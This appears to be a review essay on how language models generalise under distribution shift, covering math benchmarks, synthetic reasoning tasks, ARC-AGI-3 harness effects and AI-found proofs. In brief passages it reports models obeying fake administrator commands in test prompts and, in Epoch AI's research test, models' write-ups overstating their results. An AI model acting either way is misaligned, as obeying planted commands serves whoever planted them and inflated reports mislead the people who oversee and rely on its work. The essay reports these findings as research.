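The conflicting instructions ranged from mild suggestions to fake commands from an administrator. A model that follows a command to use a different operation may do that operation perfectly. In that case, its mistake is following the wrong instruction, which is closer to pursuing the wrong goal than to losing the ability to do arithmetic.

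Golsefid also made some problems impossible to answer and scored four models on whether they flagged this. When information was missing, all four flagged it in at least 92 percent of cases. When the premise was impossible, such as a baker selling 15 of her 12 loaves, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini flagged it only 7 to 8 percent of the time and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, flagged it 47 percent of the time.

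Greater skill at arithmetic evidently did not make models check whether a question made sense. The prompt asked every model for a final number, which may have contributed to the failures, although the models still objected when information was missing. The scoring also relied on GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested. Failing these questions shows that a model lacks a skill other than arithmetic, since the correct response is no longer a number.

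### Longer problems

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues tested ten open-source models on 50 GSM8K problems extended by one to six clauses in *Shattered Compositionality* (first released in January 2026). These clauses changed the answer, unlike the irrelevant details in GSM-Symbolic. All ten models became less accurate as the problems got longer, including those with extra training in following instructions or mathematics.

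The longer problems were also much harder. In one original problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Finding the total, 260, takes two multiplications and two additions. The longest version has nine owners, and finding the total, 327,720, takes eight multiplications and eight additions.

A model that does each step correctly 98 percent of the time will solve about 92 percent of four-step problems and 72 percent of 16-step problems, a 20-point drop even though it is just as good at each step. A drop in accuracy would show that longer problems disrupt the skill itself only if it were larger than the extra steps predict. Some of the errors do suggest a problem with keeping track, since models left out a number they had already calculated or added one twice. Zhao and colleagues saw similar errors in small networks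 they had trained on sorting, but they do not claim the cause is the same.

### Changes in what users ask

Deployed models also face changes that no researcher designed. Seegmiller and Preum (April 2026) studied these in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned three fairly small models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) on prompts and answers from one period, group of users or place, then tested them on prompts from another, in 192 combinations.

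For each test, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of a second model, fine-tuned from the same base model on prompts from the test setting.

| What changed | Model lost | Model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Group of users | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper summarises this as an average loss of 73 percent, which is the share of comparisons the model lost. It doesn't measure the fall in accuracy, since a model could lose most comparisons by a small margin. The passage of time put models at only a slight disadvantage.

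The losses did not closely follow the measured size of the shift. Prompts from different periods were less alike (average similarity 0.54, where 1 means identical) than prompts from different user groups (0.61), yet the change of users led to about twice as many losses. The test design may explain this. In the tests across time, the rival trained on all prompts up to the test month, so the two models' training data covered many of the same months. In the other tests, the two models trained on data from separate groups or places.

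The rival models may also have benefited from training on near copies of the test prompts, much as a model may have memorised GSM8K questions. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they noticed that heavy users often sent prompts built from the same template.

Doubling the size of the Qwen model barely changed how often it lost. But each size was compared with a different opponent, so this does not show whether the larger model gave better answers to unfamiliar prompts. All the models had broad pretraining, so the experiment also cannot show how much pretraining reduced the effects of the shift.

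## Reasoning models trained on known data

The training data of most large language models are private, so some researchers invent a task and choose all its training examples themselves. They can then say exactly what is new in a test, such as a longer problem, an unseen combination of familiar steps, a different format or a different rule.

Most of these experiments use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

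### A sliding-tile puzzle

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on a million solutions to this puzzle. Each solution listed a random starting board, followed by the moves a solving program made.

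The model failed on only two of 3,000 new random boards. It can't have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But it failed on a board one move from the solution and on one that was already solved, where it only had to end the game. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably contain none. Every training solution passed through a board one move from the end, but only after a list of earlier moves. The training set was large but lacked easy starting boards, and the model failed on problems much simpler than the ones it had learned to solve.

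### The "mirage" experiments

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One is a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other is a rotation that moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem required two operations in turn, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

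| Test | Solutions with every step and the answer correct |
|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| Pair that includes an unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters, after training on 4 | 0% |

The errors resembled the training data. One model had learned only to apply the cipher and then the rotation. When the researchers asked it to apply the cipher twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC but then rotated it to HFCU. Another model, trained on four-letter strings, gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem.

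The third kind of shift was in format. Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the test problems, and accuracy fell steadily as they altered more symbols. But some alterations changed more than the format. Deleting the symbol for an operation, for instance, turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. They support this with a bound like the one by Ben-David and colleagues:

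test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + an allowance for sampling

B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures the difference between training and test data on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of the test problems could occur in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The bound is therefore compatible with any result from perfect performance to complete failure, so only the experiments support the conclusion.

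The narrow choice of training tasks may explain much of the failure. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, and in the test of new pairs, models trained on three and were tested on the fourth. A model that learns three fixed routines fits such data as well as one that learns to follow any sequence of operations. Models quickly learned the unseen pair when it appeared in about 0.015 percent of the examples in further training, and training on a range of text lengths improved results on new lengths.

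### Whether the models were too small

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support many conclusions about large reasoning models. Goedecke also argues that the letter puzzles require computation rather than reasoning, because a fixed procedure solves them and the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. Goedecke also criticizes the paper for not comparing the model with people, who also reason badly outside their fields. That comparison would help readers judge whether "mirage" is a fair description, but it would not affect whether the model's accuracy survives a shift.

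A later version of the paper partly addresses the objection about model size. Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned two pretrained ones, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. On a new pair of familiar operations, the pretrained models scored 8.52 and 0.01 percent. After training on two-step problems, neither scored above 0.26 percent on one-step or three-step problems. Larger models did better under mild shifts and learned faster from added examples, but failed in the same way under larger shifts.

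These results still provide little evidence about how pretrained models reason in ordinary use. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps on a single kind of puzzle, and narrow fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing skills, as it did with CLIP. The experiment shows that a large pretrained model can learn a narrow routine when its fine-tuning data reward nothing broader.

### Longer chains of familiar steps

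In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got much better results with similar puzzles. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B to transform strings of Greek letters using five operations, such as reversing the string or doubling each symbol. Each training set in the table contained about 5,000 steps in total, so the models had similar amounts of practice.

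| Training problems | Writes out steps | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Written steps help because they turn an unfamiliar long problem into a series of familiar short ones. The final answer can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong, so its chance of error is at most the sum of the steps' chances of error. Liang and colleagues prove a version of this bound for language models. Their version assumes that the training data cover the situations in which each step will occur, and it includes an extra term for any difference between the two.

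The longer problems did not fully meet this assumption. A model that solves 99.3 percent of three-step problems would solve about 98 percent of nine-step problems if each step stayed as reliable, but the model trained on three-step problems solved only 79.3 percent. Individual steps must have become less reliable in longer chains. One cause may be that doubling the symbols can make the later strings unusually long.

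The models also handled new combinations of operations. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues removed one operation from all the multi-step training problems but kept it in the single-step ones. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still 67 to 87 percent, depending on which operation they removed.

Pretraining alone can't explain why these models succeeded where those of Zhao and colleagues failed, because Qwen3 14B was also pretrained. Liang and colleagues used more operations and more varied sequences, and fine-tuned their model more lightly. Their model also restated the current string and the remaining operations at each written step. Without this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85 to 68 percent. No experiment has tested each of these differences separately.

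Liang and colleagues also tested shifts in school mathematics. They fine-tuned two models on 30,000 worked problems, selected to differ from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer, and tested them on GSM8K. Llama 2 7B scored 39.1 percent after training on a random selection of problems, and at most 2.6 points less after training on the shifted selections. Qwen2.5 3B scored 79.2 percent after training on a random selection, and the shifts changed this by no more than one point. These shifts were mild, because the training problems still came from the same family as the test. Qwen also scored 64.4 percent before any of this training, so it already had much of its competence.

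### Formats for written steps

The way a model records its steps mattered even more in a study of route planning. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to guide a player across a grid to a treasure without falling into a lake. The 1,000 training maps were three to six squares wide. The researchers gave the model the same maps as pictures, prose, text grids or lists of coordinates, and also varied the format of its written steps.

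Models did best when they received the map as a list of coordinates. When they wrote a reason for each move and the updated coordinates, they solved 95 percent of maps of familiar sizes and 92 percent of maps seven to ten squares wide. With steps that followed A*, a standard search algorithm, they solved 98 and 89 percent, respectively. Models that wrote only the reasons, or only the final moves, failed to generalize to larger maps or longer distances. Models that received the maps as pictures consistently did worse than those that received text.

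On some of the larger maps, the start and goal were close enough to fit on a small map, so Neuhaus and colleagues also tested maps on which the two points were farther apart than in any training example. The best formats still worked fairly well, and showing several correct routes for each training map raised accuracy to 91 percent on larger maps of this kind. The training maps stayed the same, so this improvement came from the more varied solutions.

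Accuracy dropped sharply when even the shortest route required many turns or directions of movement. The model had learned to cover longer distances, but more winding routes were difficult in a different way. Further fine-tuning on maps with such routes restored much of the lost accuracy.

### Separate skills and whole tasks

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model taught simple skills one at a time can combine them. The tasks used data structures, which are ways for programs to organise information. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3]. Positions count from 0, so the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

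The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3 4B on single skills and another on composed tasks, for the same number of steps. Training on single skills often improved those skills but had little effect on composed tasks. Training on composed tasks improved those tasks and generally preserved or improved the single skills. Both copies were about equally good at single insertions and deletions, so a lack of basic practice can't fully explain the difference.

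The difference was largest when a task split into branches and the model had to combine their results. The copy trained on single skills was near perfect on individual steps, but its accuracy on the whole task fell to almost zero as problems got longer. Training on whole tasks helped considerably, though accuracy still fell steeply with length. Models have to practise carrying intermediate results forward and combining them. Consistent with this, Liang and colleagues found that training on one-step problems alone prepared their model poorly for long chains. But once a model had practised combining some operations, it could combine them with another that it had learned only in isolation.

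### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions that a program generated from templates. SFT worked well on problems of the trained lengths but much less well on longer ones, where RL held up better. Chu, Zhai and colleagues had drawn the same contrast in the title of a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

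That title overgeneralizes. Liang et al. and Neuhaus et al. both used supervised fine-tuning, and their best models handled problems well beyond the training range. The content of the worked solutions made a large difference in both studies, so a comparison that uses one set of templates may partly measure how good those templates are.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to generalize. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5 7B to take a short program's code and output and find two different inputs that would produce that output. After training on 18 programs, the model reached about 90 percent accuracy on six others of the same kind. It stayed above 80 percent when asked for three to six inputs instead of two. But its accuracy fell to 6 percent on programs whose outputs differed in length from their inputs.

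The model had also changed its method. On the familiar kind of program, another language model classified 85 percent of its solutions as working out the input from the code. On the three harder kinds of test, this share fell below half, and the model more often guessed whole inputs one after another, often until it ran out of space. If only one six-digit input works, guessing could take a million attempts, while working out one digit at a time takes six steps. With ten digits, guessing could take ten billion attempts instead of ten steps.

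Pang and Wang replaced half of the training problems with ones that had only a single correct input. Although these were less like the test problems, which asked for several inputs, and were not clearly harder, the model used the step-by-step method almost twice as often on the shifted tests and was much more accurate. Pang and Wang's explanation is that guessing is less likely to succeed when there is only one right answer, so the reward distinguishes more clearly between guessing and the step-by-step method. Their further experiments indicated that greater variety in the training tasks was not the main cause.

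When these problems made up three quarters of the training set, the model used the better method even more often than with an equal mixture, but it was less accurate. It made more mistakes carrying out the method and had less practice at finding several answers.

### Low accuracy without lost skill

Like the CoinRun agent, a language model can fail a test while still having the skill to pass it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that do this. They fine-tuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused to answer those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. At first, the model chose each character about half the time.

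The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model was soon answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training on questions labelled B had the opposite effect, and other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

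Barzdukas and colleagues present these models as proof that a model can do well in training and poorly elsewhere, and do not expect natural failures to look much like them. The fall to zero reflects a learned refusal, so it is not evidence that competence is fragile. The collapse that Pang and Wang found is less clear-cut, because their model kept attempting the problems but used a method that could not solve most of them.

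### Which changes the models handled

The size of a change does not reliably predict whether a model will still perform well. The models trained by Zhao and colleagues failed when given one extra letter, while a model trained by Liang and colleagues solved most problems with three times as many steps as any in its training set. Models did best on longer problems and new combinations when the individual steps were familiar, the training tasks had included varied combinations, and the written steps contained all the information needed for the next one. They did worst when the test required an operation or structure that was absent from the training tasks.

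The evidence is strongest for the effects of training tasks and the format of the written steps, because researchers changed these while holding much else fixed. The advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning is less certain. Only one study here compared a wide range of model sizes. Size made little difference under its larger shifts, but its models all learned from very narrow data. The other studies mostly used models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, so they can't show how much scale would help when the training tasks are also broad.

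## Tasks designed to be new

Researchers can also test leading models on tasks designed to be unlike anything already published. AI researcher François Chollet explained the reasoning for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A high score on a known task may only show how much practice a system has had, so Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two programs play a game equally well, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed a million.

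Chollet built a test on this principle called ARC-AGI, now in its third version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, runs the test and describes all three versions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, where an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling in every enclosed area. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers does not help. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, shapes and space, and people solve one in about 30 seconds on average.

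Language models made almost no progress on these puzzles for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that scores rose from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, then scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so the format was not new to it.

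ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning, such as applying several rules in order. People take about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 public competition, which limits entrants' computation, scored 24 percent at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this year's winner scored 91.25 percent.

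The foundation's researchers doubt that scores on these two versions still measure adaptation to new tasks. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The training data would then contain something close to almost any puzzle of this kind, even if no hidden puzzle had leaked. The researchers believe this has happened, intentionally or not. In one of their tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are the codes used in ARC-AGI files, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC-AGI. This shows that the model had learned from ARC-AGI material, but not how much its score depended on it.

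### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do and how to win by experimenting. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. They compared games within the set by asking whether one program that played two games could be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs. If so, the two games were probably too similar.

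Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and have deliberately different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did in earlier versions.

The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people:

score for a level = (actions in the human baseline / actions the model took)²

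A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 gets 1 percent for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for a third. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, with three times as many actions as the baseline, would score 1/15 × 1/9, or about 0.7 percent. A model can therefore make some real progress and still score below 1 percent, and its score can climb steeply once it starts to finish games.

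The foundation describes the games as 100 percent solvable by people, meaning only that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it describes a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

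### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5 percent, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1 and 0.4 percent. Two newer models did no better in May. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their attempts. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy, and people checked the findings.

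The models often identified what a key did without working out how it helped them win. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. Broad pretraining did some harm here, because superficial resemblances led the models to apply the wrong knowledge. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level with the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects, and the model never recovered. Its theory was a small example of a shortcut, since it fitted the one level the model had seen and failed on the next.

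Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8 percent on July 9 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 percent on July 24. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent in November.

### What the harness changes

ARC Prize kept its first harness simple so that it would treat all models alike. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness held back GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when it exceeded 175,000 characters.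 Each view of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 views, fewer than the roughly 50 actions people take to complete one level of one public game.

OpenAI's researchers turned on two settings that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and wrote about a sixth as much text. The researchers estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the same games. These figures are not comparable with the model's 7.8 percent on the hidden games, which are harder.

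The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings, provided they are available to all customers and were not developed for this test. ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations.

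| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The choice of harness also changes how much a model gains from reasoning for longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. With the adapter, they were all between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, even with effort set to "none".

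The adapter gives a fairer comparison with the people who played the games, because they kept their memory from one move to the next. It also better shows whether competence extends to new tasks, since a model that forgets its plans would struggle with a long familiar game too. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

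Some harnesses provide much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan. Without changes to their weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99 percent. These scores are for the public games, and the researchers retried games with low scores using a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

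The July models could evidently play the public games well when people supplied a good strategy, but such help does not always transfer from one game to another. When the foundation's researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University, the harness raised the score on a version of one game from 0 to 97.1 percent, but the score on another game stayed at 0. GPT-6 Astra needed less such help. Its notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact algebraic shorthand it made up during play, which resembles the strategy that Zeng and colleagues had built into their harness.

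### Actions compared with people

With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration. Leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

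By Chollet's definition this is a striking result, but the measure counts only actions, not the computation a model does before each move, which can be extensive. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The testers also earned $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they took, so they had little reason to spend a long time thinking just to save a move.

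### Strong on puzzles, weak on games

Other models improved much less evenly. Several nearly match the leaders on ARC-AGI-1 but can hardly play the games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
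| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on both sets of puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. That gap would be surprising if the puzzles measured a general ability to learn new rules. It is easier to explain if some developers trained their models on many similar puzzles, as the foundation's researchers suspect, and that training did not help with the games.

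The harness may account for part of the gap. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes scores from both harnesses, and the results page does not show which one produced each score. The harness is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the leading models scored 50 to 81 percent even with the standard one. The scoring formula also exaggerates differences by squaring efficiency and giving more weight to later levels. Several of the weaker models are smaller or cheaper versions in their families, which suggests that size matters more for the games than for the puzzles. But ARC Prize does not list model sizes, and smaller models may also have had different training.

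### What could have caused the rise

Scores for models from the same few companies rose from below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent in six months. Direct memorisation is unlikely to explain the rise, because the tested games were hidden and differed from the public ones. There is still a small risk of a leak, because the companies' servers process the hidden games during testing.

Training on similar games is more plausible. A developer could generate thousands of small games with unknown rules and reward a model for winning them, much as developers may have done with puzzles. The public games provide examples to copy, and a computer can easily check whether a player has won. The model might then have learned useful habits, such as trying each key once and writing down its effect. These would be real skills that apply to hidden games with different rules, but they might not help with other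 kinds of unfamiliar tasks. The published results don't show how much of this training the leading models had.

Reasoning at test time clearly matters for the puzzles. As of March 2026, the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without extended reasoning, despite enormous pretraining. The foundation's researchers conclude that pretraining alone did not enable models to handle new puzzles. The role of reasoning in the games is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent with its reasoning effort set to "none", but it may have reasoned in its visible replies, and its training had probably included a great deal of reasoning.

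Systems can reach moderate scores on the puzzles without pretraining on broad data. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time with no other data and solved roughly 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that reached 44 percent after an hour and a half of training on the ARC puzzles alone. Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so this model had to recombine familiar ideas rather than learn new ones. Faisal reports a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. These systems score far below the leading models, and the difference may be due to pretraining, size, reasoning or practice on similar puzzles.

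More computation in training is probably not the main cause of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan was discussing capabilities in general, not ARC-AGI-3, and "algorithmic progress" can include better training tasks as well as better designs. But if he is right, the rise is only weak evidence that scaling up computation makes competence carry over to new tasks.

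An experiment could separate these causes by training versions of one model at several sizes, with and without game-like tasks, and testing them all on the hidden games with the same harness. Only companies with large budgets could run it on a leading model.

### New mathematics

Puzzle designers can never be sure that their tasks are unlike anything in a model's training data, but with an unsolved mathematical problem, at least the answer cannot be there. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A computer can check both proofs step by step.

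No one had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so Claude could not have memorised a proof. This is much stronger evidence of competence on a new problem than any puzzle score. It shows that language models can do more than repeat solutions from their training data.

Claude's methods may have been more familiar than the proof itself. Mathematicians have written a great deal about the Riemann hypothesis, and a new proof can combine known techniques in a new way, as the image models in earlier experiments combined sketches of cats with photographs of dogs. Claude also had expert help. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. In the Navier–Stokes case, the origin of the main idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI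 took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Famous proofs are also weak evidence of how often models succeed, because people hear about the problems that AI has solved but not about all the ones it has tried. Success can take enormous effort, too. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. A system that uses this much effort is almost the opposite of Chollet's efficient learner, though it solved a problem that everyone else had failed to solve.

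Such an effort depends on reliable checking. Suppose a single attempt at a difficult step has one chance in a thousand of being right. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If a computer can check each attempt, the system will find the right one and move on. Without a checker, the system couldn't tell the right attempt from the thousands of wrong ones.

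A correct proof may also leave mathematicians without new understanding. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians were not learning much from OpenAI's solution. This complaint is about the proof's value to people and does not make the proof less of an achievement for the system that found it.

### Research and paid work

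AI has done less well at inventing a new way to train models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to find a training method as good as a recent human invention that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

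Two newer models did better, but their training data already included the human method. A few months can spoil a test of novelty, because new models are trained on papers published in the meantime. The newer models still did not fully solve the task, so exposure to the method was not enough for them to carry it out. The test covers a single invention, so the 15 percent result is not a general measure of how inventive a model is.

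Epoch has also tested models on tasks from its own work. Leading models met about two-thirds of the criteria in the grading rubric. This score does not measure the share of tasks they completed, because a report can meet most of the criteria and still contain an error that makes it unusable.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, sets a stricter standard. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

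This is a very large improvement in about a year, on work that people pay for. But the best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects. The index doesn't separate unfamiliar projects from familiar ones, so it cannot show whether the failures are due to distribution shift. A model could fail because a project is long or demands high quality, even if its training data contain many similar projects.

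### Checkable answers and familiar tasks

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on hidden games with unknown rules but about 21 percent on freelance projects. If familiarity determined how well a model does, it would probably have done better on the freelance projects, because people have written far more about such work than about games designed to resemble nothing else. A more obvious difference is that a computer can check whether a player has won a game, whereas people have to judge a freelance project.

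Checkable answers let a developer reward a model during training for correct answers on millions of problems without paying people to grade them. They also let a model in use test its attempts and discard the bad ones. The foundation's researchers argue that reasoning models can automate work in a field only if they have sufficient knowledge of it from pretraining and the field provides an exact measure of correctness. On this account, AI spreads to new fields as companies collect data and build checkers for them. Models would then succeed in more fields more because fewer conditions are unfamiliar to them than because they handle unfamiliar conditions better.

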